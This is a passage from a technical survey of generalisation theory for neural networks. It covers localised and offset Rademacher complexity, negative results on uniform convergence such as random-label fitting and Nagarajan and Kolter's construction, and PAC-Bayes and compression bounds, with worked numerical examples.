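Without any such condition, localisation can still use the fact that losses are never negative. A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so functions with a small test loss automatically have a small variance. If the best function in the class has test loss A, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson prove that the function with the lowest training loss has an excess error of at most a constant times

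√(A·r*) + r*.

If A = 0, this gives the fast rate with no assumption about noise. If A = 0.05 and r* = 0.001, the first term is 0.007, seven times larger than r*. For a fixed A above 0, the bound shrinks only like √r*, which is essentially the global rate. Neural networks that can fit their task almost perfectly are therefore a favourable case.

The variance condition holds automatically for squared loss when errors are bounded and the class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) gives this as the standard example. Network classes are usually not convex, because representing the average of two networks generally takes a larger network.

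In a class of only two functions, one can have a small excess error and still be far from the better one. Suppose one function always predicts 1/2 and the other always predicts −1/2, and the labels lie between −1/2 and 1/2 with a mean of 0.001. The second function's excess squared error is only 0.002, but its predictions differ from the first's by 1. The squared distance between them is therefore 500 times the excess error, and this ratio grows without limit as the mean label approaches 0. If the class also includes all the constants in between, the best prediction is 0.001, and the excess error of any other constant equals its squared distance from 0.001.

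Similar conditions appear in proofs that do not use complexity measures. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) bounds the excess error using how much a method's output changes when one training example changes. It uses a generalised Bernstein condition that compares each output with a best solution, which may differ between outputs, so the condition suits problems with many equally good solutions.

### Estimating r* from the sample

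The fixed point r* depends on the unknown distribution, so Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson define an empirical version. This version uses random signs on the sample and selects functions by their mean square on the sample, so a learner can in principle calculate it without knowing the distribution. They prove that with high probability the empirical fixed point is at least r* and, for B up to 10, at most 3,969 times r*.

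The loss is also large in practice. The empirical ψ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by 20 and doubles the permitted mean square. In the example with 60 parameters and 60,000 examples, these changes raise the fixed point from 0.001 to about 0.8, and the theorem then multiplies it by at least 6.

Localised complexity is easy to calculate for kernel classes because the calculation needs only the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. For classifiers, it requires repeatedly finding the function with the lowest weighted training error on partly random labels. Localisation adds little computation to the global calculation, but the global calculation is already too hard for neural networks.

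Their data-dependent bound on the excess error also needs a convex class, and it measures complexity in a ball around the trained function. The mean squared distance from the trained function can be more than 2,800 times r within that ball, so the ball can contain much of the class unless r is very small.

### Subtracting the square

Offset Rademacher complexity removes the need for a fixed point. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced it for regression in *Learning with Square Loss* (2015). For a class of functions g and a constant c ≥ 0, it is

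E [ largest value over g of (1/n)·Σ ( sᵢ·g(xᵢ) − c·g(xᵢ)² ) ],

where the sᵢ are random signs. With c = 0, this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. With c above 0, a function that matches the signs by taking large values also pays for those values, so large functions rarely attain the maximum.

The subtracted square comes from the convexity of the class. The function with the lowest squared training loss is the one whose values on the sample are closest to the labels. In a convex class, the training loss of any other function, including f*, exceeds the lowest loss by at least the mean squared distance between the two functions on the sample. The offset includes this squared distance directly, whereas localised proofs recover it through the variance condition.

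For a d-dimensional linear class, we can calculate the offset complexity exactly. If the functions' values on the sample span d dimensions, the best g is the projection of the sign vector onto this space, divided by 2c. The projection has an expected squared length of d, so the offset complexity is

d/(4cn).

For d = 1000, n = 60,000 and c = 1, this is 0.004. The result holds without any limit on the size of the functions, while the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this class is infinite.

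For classes that are not convex, *Learning with Square Loss* analyses a two-step method called the Star estimator. It finds the function with the lowest training loss, then minimises the training loss again over the line segments between this function and the other members of the class. In the example with the predictions 1/2 and −1/2, the segment contains every constant between them, so the estimator can return one close to 0.001. The returned function may lie outside the original class, and for neural networks it is a weighted average of two networks. Training would also have to find the lowest loss twice.

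*Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) extends the approach to other losses and to high-probability bounds. It replaces the Bernstein condition with an offset condition on the learning method: the method's training loss must be lower than that of f* by at least a constant times the squared distance between their predictions, up to a small error. This moves the assumption from the distribution to the method, which a designer can choose, but ordinary gradient descent on a network does not generally satisfy it. *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves lower bounds on the offset complexity in terms of a dimension related to the fat-shattering dimension, so rich classes still have large offset complexity.

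### A separate radius for each function

Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, object to the use of a single r* for every function. In their uniform localised convergence principle, each function f has its own size T(f), such as its variance or its test loss. Suppose that for each fixed r, the gap of all functions with T(f) ≤ r is at most ψ(r) with high probability. Then, with high probability, every function with T(f) above a small threshold r₀ satisfies

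gap of f ≤ ψ(2T(f)).

The proof uses a union bound over the radii r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀ and so on. If T(f) is at most 1 and r₀ is one in a million, there are about 21 radii, so splitting the failure probability among them adds only about 3 to log(1/η). The principle needs neither the variance condition nor the growth condition on ψ. Getting a fast rate from it still requires showing that T(f) is small for the trained function.

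The older theorem in effect replaces ψ(T(f)) by √(r*·T(f)). The two are equal if ψ grows like √r, as it does for classes with a fixed number of parameters. For richer classes, ψ grows more slowly and the replacement makes the bound looser. In the kernel example, ψ(r) is about √(2√r/n). For a function with T(f) = 0.01, ignoring other constants, the bounds are as follows.

| Examples n | Global measure | √(r*·T(f)) | ψ(T(f)) |
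|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.00045 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000041 | 0.00013 | 0.000014 |

For a function whose loss stays at 0.01, the bound based on r* shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so at a billion examples it is three times as large as the global measure. The new bound shrinks like 1/√n and is still tighter when the loss is small.

Xu and Zeevi use the principle to design an estimator that penalises the spread of the losses, and prove that its error has the best possible dependence on the variance and n for rich classes. They also apply the principle to gradients instead of losses, which gives fast rates for gradient descent on several non-convex problems with a fixed number of parameters. These rates depend on the size of the gradients at the best parameters, not on the largest gradients anywhere.

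### Gradient descent near a reference network

Localisation has produced a fast rate for deep networks, under strong conditions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, study fully connected ReLU networks with L hidden layers, inputs of length 1 and the logistic loss, which falls smoothly towards 0 as the margin grows. Gradient descent trains the hidden layers while the output weights stay fixed. The average test loss of the networks along the training run is at most of order

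L⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. Here γ is a margin in the space of weights. At the random initial weights, there must be a single direction of length 1 such that a small step along it raises the score of the correct label at a rate of at least γ for every training example.

The proof uses this assumption to construct a reference network by moving the weights a distance of 2·log(T)/γ in that direction, where T is the number of training steps. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point, so the reference network has a margin of nearly 2·log T on each example and a training loss of at most 1/T.

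Near-linearity also limits where gradient descent can go. In each step, the squared distance from the current weights to the reference network rises by at most

3η × (loss of the reference network) − η × (current training loss),

where η is now the step size. Let F be 3ηT times the reference network's training loss plus its squared distance from the initial weights. Adding up the steps shows that every network along the run stays within √F of the reference network, and that the average training loss is at most F/(ηT). Under the margin assumption, F is of order 1/γ² up to logarithms, however long the run.

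Li and colleagues then need only the complexity of networks within this distance. They replace F by an upper limit that does not depend on the sample and show that the Rademacher complexity R of these networks is about √(F/n). For the logistic loss, an inequality of Srebro and colleagues bounds the generalisation gap, up to logarithms and a term of order 1/n, by

√(training loss)·R + R².

If ηT is about n, the training loss is about F/n, so both terms are of order F/n. For γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, F/n is about 0.0017, ignoring logarithms, while R alone is 0.041. The fast rate therefore comes from a small training loss and a class whose radius does not grow during training. The remaining factor of L⁶ comes from limits on how much the networks' outputs can vary near the starting point.

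This factor is large. For γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.11 for two hidden layers and 1.2 for three. An earlier bound by Chen and colleagues for very wide networks is of order L^(3/2)/(γ√n). The new bound is smaller only if n exceeds about L⁹/γ², which for the same γ is 51,200 for two hidden layers and 10¹¹ for ten.

The required width is also far larger than the widths used in practice. In the conference version of the paper, it grows only as a power of log n, but also as L¹⁶/γ⁸. The revised version adds a factor of n³ to the requirement for the test loss and leaves open whether the width without this factor is enough. With two layers, γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the revised requirement is at least 10²⁷ neurons per layer.

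The experiments used two-layer networks of width 128, trained for 500 steps. The label depended on only two of the d input coordinates, for which 1/γ is at most of order d, so the theorem predicts an error of order d²/n. The measured test error was about 0.15·d²/n, both when n varied at d = 6 and when d varied at n = 64. This suggests that the rate holds at widths much smaller than the theorem requires. But for d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, and a sample of 64 draws contains about 63% of them, so the experiment gives little evidence about realistic data.

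### Few inputs near the boundary

The rate also improves if few inputs lie near the decision boundary. García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, assume that an input lies within ε of the boundary with probability at most Cε^s for every ε, where s is the margin exponent. Unlike the Tsybakov condition, which concerns label noise, this assumption concerns distance in input space, and the labels in their setting are noiseless.

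They also assume that the boundary is made up of pieces of Barron functions, which a network with one hidden layer of N neurons can approximate everywhere to within a constant times √(d/N), where d is the input dimension. They further assume that the inputs don't concentrate in thin layers around surfaces.

A network that places the boundary to within about 1/√N, for a fixed d, is wrong only on inputs that close to it. Apart from constants, its error is at most N^(−s/2). More neurons lower this error but enlarge the function class. García and Petersen bound the logarithm of its covering number by the number of non-zero weights times a logarithmic factor, so the cost of learning is about N/n. Setting N^(−s/2) equal to N/n gives N = n^(2/(2+s)) and an error of order

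n^(−s/(2+s)),

up to a factor of 1 + log n.

The complexity term is N/n instead of √(N/n) because the labels have no noise, so the variance of the loss is at most its mean. With √(N/n), the same balance would give a rate of n^(−s/(2+2s)), which is never faster than 1/√n. For s = 2, localisation improves the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/2), and for large s the localised rate approaches 1/n.

An earlier result for boundaries with ℓ derivatives has an exponent that falls towards 0 as the input dimension grows. For 784 dimensions, ℓ = 2, s = 2 and no label noise, that exponent is 0.005, compared with 0.5 in the new result. Both results use the margin condition, so most of the difference comes from the new result's stronger assumption about the boundary.

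In simulations with 3, 50 and 784 input dimensions, the test error fell at close to the predicted rate as n and s increased. The covering bound is too large to guarantee anything at this scale. For s = 2 and n = 60,000, the balance gives about 245 neurons per layer. If each neuron in the first layer is connected to all 784 inputs, that layer has about 192,000 weights, and the bound on the log covering number is at least 200 times n.

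### Does a smaller radius reduce the dimension?

Li and Xu, in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that standard localisation shrinks the radius of a class but leaves its dimension unchanged. They accept that shrinking the radius is enough for fast rates, but not that it explains why networks with more parameters than examples generalise.

The objection is correct for a class that extends equally in all directions. Shrinking a ball does not reduce its dimension d, so the fixed point is d/n. For the digit network, with 78,601 parameters and 60,000 examples, d/n is 1.3, and no choice of radius lowers it.

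The total number of dimensions can be a poor guide to the localised bound when a class extends much further in some directions than in others. The kernel class with eigenvalues 1/j², for example, has infinitely many dimensions, but with a million examples the best bound counts only 63 of them as parameters. Localisation selects the precision at which the other dimensions are too small to matter much, and the number that remain depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall.

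Neural networks are harder to analyse because these directions change during training. A kernel has one set of eigenvalues for the whole class, but each trained network has its own learned features, so an upper bound for all networks near f* must allow for every set of features among them. The gradient-descent result avoids this problem by keeping the weights so close to their initial values that the features barely change. In principle, the local Rademacher complexity of a nonlinear class could still be small, because its definition selects functions by their outputs and not their weights, but nobody has an efficient way to calculate it for deep networks. Li and Xu build on the principle of Xu and Zeevi, which gives each function its own size T(f). For that size they use pointwise dimension, which is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of a small ball around the trained network.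 It can therefore differ from one trained network to another.

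## Can bounds of this kind explain why deep networks generalise?

An explanation of why networks generalise should at least distinguish a network that has learned to recognise images from one that has memorised noise. Several well-known results show that large families of bounds cannot do this, or cannot do it reliably.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition architecture, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network had 1,649,402 weights, and the optimiser and its settings were the same in both runs. Without regularisation, the network fitted every training image both times. It then labelled 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones,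 which is about chance for ten categories.

A bound that depends only on the function class and the sample size has the same value for the run with true labels and the run with random labels. It must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random labels, so it is too loose to explain the gap of 0.14 for the true ones. Bounds based on the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity of the whole class have this problem.

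Fitting n arbitrary labels doesn't take a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n + d weights are enough for inputs with d coordinates. They choose a direction along which the training points all have different positions, and give each point a ReLU neuron that switches on just before it. Later neurons are still 0 at earlier points, so the output weights can be set one point at a time to match the labels. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this construction uses 103,072 weights.

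The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained network. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves that even when a class can memorise any data set, some learning algorithms for it have a small generalisation gap, provided the class contains a good function. So the obvious repair is to discard from the class the functions that training would never return.

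### Keeping only the networks that training returns

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a problem in which this repair fails completely. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D Gaussian numbers whose squares add up to about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

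On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the score and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, this standard deviation is 1, and the classifier misclassifies about 3 in 100,000 new inputs. On a training input, the margin is about 36, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds 32.

If we reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the signal and the label, the margins become 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every point wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original.

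Uniform convergence means bounding the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class at once, on all samples except a fraction η. The excluded samples must be the same for every function. For η up to 1/4, some sample and its reversal both remain, and the classifier trained on the first misclassifies every point in the second. Its test error is about 0.00003, so the uniform bound is at least 0.9999. Pruning the class further doesn't help, because every classifier left in it is already almost perfect on new data.

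A standard norm bound fails in the same way. The weights have norm about 6√n, the inputs have norm about 5.7, and the margin is about 36. The factors of √n cancel, so before constants the bound is 6 × 5.7/36 ≈ 0.94 for every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all of these points, even though its test error kept falling with more training data. The effect depends on the gap between the spheres. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied.

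The classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does badly on a sample and well on new data, whereas a guarantee of good accuracy only has to rule out doing well on the sample and badly on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not cover a purely one-sided bound, but point out that existing techniques bound the gap between sample and new-data error in both directions. They show this for covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and the usual bounds for deterministic networks that start from a prior.

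### When the trained function is all we know

Bartlett and Long's own theorem does concern guarantees of good accuracy. Its setting is linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where the learner picks the smallest coefficients that fit the noisy data exactly. The theorem covers any bound on the excess error (the test error beyond the unavoidable noise) that depends only on the fitted function, the number of examples n and the failure probability, is valid for a broad set of distributions, and does not worsen quickly as data are added. For any such bound, there are Gaussian problems on which the excess error shrinks like 1/√n, while for most sample sizes the bound stays above a constant with probability at least one half.

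The proof compares two input distributions. The first is continuous, so new inputs never coincide with training inputs and fitting the noise does little harm. The second has a number of possible inputs proportional to n, and the sample contains many of them. If the sample size equals the number of possible inputs, about 37% of the inputs occur exactly once. The fitted function reproduces the noisy label at each of these, which adds the noise variance to its error there.

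The fitted functions have the same distribution in both situations, once we average repeated labels and match the sample sizes. A bound that depends only on the function must therefore be large in both. A bound that also depends on the training inputs could account for the repeated inputs, and the theorem does not cover such bounds.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider bounds that can depend on the sample. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every algorithm and every distribution, and they ask whether one can exist.

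There are 2^d ways to assign one of two labels to each of d images. An algorithm sees n ≤ d/2 training examples and returns a function that labels all d images. If it favours one function h, and h happens to be the true labelling, its test error is 0. If it instead picks at random among the functions that fit the sample, it is wrong on about half of the images it has not seen, an error of at least 1/4. Someone who knows only the sample and the returned function cannot tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the test error is off by about 1/8 or more in one of them. This happens for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and labelling.

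Tailoring a bound to the learning algorithm helps only partly. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd, and any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. When the true function is a parity, a learner that returns a parity is either perfect or no better than chance. Gastpar and colleagues study learners that favour a particular subfamily of parities. If such a learner is deterministic and sees at least six examples, but no more examples than there are input bits, then for any estimator of its test error there is a true parity for which the estimate is off by at least 0.25 with probability above 0.32. An algorithm that does well on part of a rich class cannot also have a bound that is tight across the whole class.

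The five results rest on different assumptions.

| Result | What the bound may use | Where it must be loose |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Function class and sample size | Any task whose network can also fit random labels |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Distribution, algorithm and trained function, if the proof limits gaps in both directions | Particular problems, linear and nonlinear |
| Bartlett and Long | Trained function, sample size and failure probability | Some Gaussian problems for least-norm regression |
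| Gastpar and colleagues, first result | Sample, trained function and class | Many pairs of algorithm and labelling, for n at most half the VC dimension |
| Gastpar and colleagues, second result | The algorithm as well | Some distributions, for algorithms that learn part of a rich class |

Gastpar and colleagues call a setting overparameterised if no algorithm can learn every distribution in it from n examples. This definition depends on which labellings we regard as possible, not on the number of weights. They accept that others may doubt whether it describes practice, and they suggest avoiding the problem by making assumptions about either the distribution or the algorithm.

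### Two replies

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a nearby function that depends less on the sample. The trained function's generalisation gap is then the surrogate's gap, plus the amount by which the trained function's test loss exceeds the surrogate's, minus the corresponding difference in training loss.

One of their examples has inputs of 2d bits and a classifier that errs only on the exact opposites of its training points. With 100 bits and 60,000 examples, its test error is below 10⁻²⁴. Uniform convergence fails because a sample made of the opposites is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits, so it errs on a given opposite only if the new bits match the original ones, which has probability 2^(−k).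 Their bound on the gap is 0.85 for k = 20 and 0.0008 for k = 30.

In Negrea and colleagues' second example, least-norm regression, the surrogate is the fit to the labels without noise. Nobody could compute it in practice, but it separates the part of the error that uniform convergence explains from the part that needs another argument. They do not construct a surrogate for a trained deep network.

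The other reply is to compare only functions that fit the sample exactly. The classifier trained on Nagarajan and Kolter's original sample does not fit the reversed one, so it is excluded from the comparison on the reversed sample. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues prove such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian data in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021). Every function in the class that fits the sample exactly has test loss at most about w²/n, where w is the Gaussian mean width of the class after scaling by the spread of the data, defined using absolute values of the inner products.

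For least-norm regression this gives a test loss of about

(σ + ‖w*‖·√(T/n))²,

where σ² is the noise variance, w* the true coefficients and T the total variance of the data in its minor directions. If σ and ‖w*‖ are 1 and T = n/100, the limit is 1.21, and no method can do better than 1. The absence of a constant in front matters a great deal. An extra factor of 2 would give 2.42, and the bound would never approach 1 however much data we collected. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, though Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the result should not hold more widely.

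### Do the negative results cover adaptive bounds?

The random-label argument does not rule out bounds based on covers of the data, because a mutual covering depends on the labels. If we shuffle the labels, close neighbours get different labels and the cover needs nearly one ball per point. The sample compression bound is then vacuous, as it should be. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not apply to this bound either, because it uses each classifier's error only on the points that did not determine that classifier. But the bound is vacuous in their example, because every training point contributes to the weights. Gastpar and colleagues' first result does apply, so the compression bound cannot be tight for all labellings. Assuming that the classes have a small covering is an assumption about the distribution, which is the first of the two ways they give to avoid this limit.

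Classes that depend on the data or the training run do worse. The bounds based on Jacobians or on the distance from the initial weights still use uniform convergence over classes chosen in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter extend their result to bounds that take a different value for each function, so measuring a norm after training does not avoid the problem. An augmented loss does not help either, because it is at least as large as the ordinary loss. It is therefore also 1 on the reversed sample, and the resulting bound on the test error is at least about 1/2.

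Local complexity does not avoid this problem in the linear example. It keeps only functions with a small error, but every function that training returns has a test error near 0, so localisation removes none of them. For almost every sample, the class contains a function that gets the whole sample wrong. By a standard symmetry argument, the local Rademacher complexity is therefore at least about 1/2, and the fixed point r* is no smaller. This holds even though the final theorem is one-sided.

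Pointwise dimension is the exception. The general theorem in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* measures the distance between two functions by how much their losses differ on the training sample and new data together. In the linear example, the prior can be a distribution over classifiers that have zero weight on the noise coordinates and a random direction in the signal coordinates. Half of these classifiers are perfect. Each of them agrees with the trained classifier on the training sample and on nearly all new inputs, so a tiny ball around the trained classifier contains half of the prior. The pointwise dimension is log 2, and for 10,000 examples its term in the bound is √(log 2/10,000), or 0.008, before constants. On the reversed sample, the same ball would contain almost none of the prior, so the theorem does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter.

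However, measuring the distance requires knowing how the trained classifier behaves on new data, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the bound. The perfect classifiers here play much the same role as Negrea and colleagues' surrogates. The paper also gives a version that uses only the training sample, but it needs an extra condition on the learned features, and proving that condition from simpler properties of the features is an open problem.

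### Bounds that are small enough to mean something

The most successful numerical guarantees come from PAC-Bayes bounds. These concern a randomised network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. Let P be a prior chosen before seeing the data, and let KL(Q‖P) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. With probability at least 1 − η, for every Q,

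kl(training error, test error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/η) ) / (n − 1),

where kl(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). If Q is the prior restricted to a small ball around one function, KL(Q‖P) is exactly that function's pointwise dimension.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with about 470,000 weights to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the weights, and the amount of noise in each, to make the bound as small as possible. The divergence came to 5,144 and the randomised network's training error to 2.8%. The right-hand side is then about 0.094, which limits the test error to 16.1%, compared with a measured test error of 3.4%. On random labels the divergence was about 201,000, and the same formula gives a limit of 99%. So this bound distinguishes true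 labels from random ones, which measures of the whole class cannot do.

Compression bounds use a prior that favours short descriptions. A network described in b bits gets prior weight 2^(−b), so b·log 2 replaces log N in the bound. For the bound on the gap to fall below 0.5 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the network has to fit into about 4.5 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network takes 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. A useful bound therefore requires training the network in a form that compresses extremely well.

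*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) gives upper bounds on test error of 58% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet, where guessing gives 90% and 99.9%. Using part of the training data to choose the prior lowered the bounds to about 17% and 41%. In 2024 a group including Lotfi extended the approach to language models the size of GPT-2. The bound on the average loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens.

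These numbers are weaker certificates than a simple test set provides. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out images determine the test error to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, for any network and without compression. Choosing a prior on part of the training data is a step towards using a held-out set. Gastpar and colleagues argue that a held-out set gives little insight into why an algorithm works, so generalisation bounds have to be justified by what they explain.

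These bounds apply to a compressed or randomised network, not to the one that ordinary training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the bounds are small largely because the modification removes the parts of the weights that fit noise in the sample.

### Do the bounds move with the error?

A loose bound could still explain something if it rose and fell with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by varying the number n of training images. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds that contain spectral norms, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. They grew because the weights moved further from their starting point as n increased. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

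In the largest comparison of this kind, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. Many of the measures that appear in bounds tended to rank networks in the wrong order, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out. Measures of how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights did better. Gastpar and colleagues think their theorem partly explains the failures, because most published bounds make no assumption that would let them be tight.

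### What an explanation would have to add

If a network compresses to a few kilobytes and the bound on its error is small, the bound guarantees that the compressed network generalises, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent found a compressible network, or why images have labels that such a network can fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, see a similar gap in accounts that attribute generalisation to a preference for simple solutions in training. Classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a class of models, whereas these accounts rely on the simplicity of a single model, such as a small norm. The paper argues that no theorem connects generalisation with the simplicity of one model, and that appeals to simplicity conceal an assumption about the world. A bound with a prior does assign a number to a single network,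 but that number depends on a prior chosen in advance, and other networks would count as simple under a different prior.

Some recent theorems make the assumption about the world explicit. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, assume that a two-layer network of some small width W₀ can label every input correctly with margin c. They prove that any wider network of this type that minimises the training loss, with all weights between −1 and 1, has a test error of at most order

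W₀/(cW) + d·(W₀ + c)·√(log 4d)/(c√n),

for width W, input dimension d and an activation function with slope at most 1, plus a small term for the failure probability. Extra width lowers the bound. One can see why by noting that a wide network has room for many copies of the small one, whose scores add up, so its margins grow along with its complexity.

With W₀ = 10, c = 1 and 60,000 examples, the second term is, ignoring constants, 0.13 for inputs with two coordinates and about 100 for 784-pixel MNIST images. Under an explicit assumption about the data, the theorem explains why extra width does no harm, but it gives no useful bound for images.
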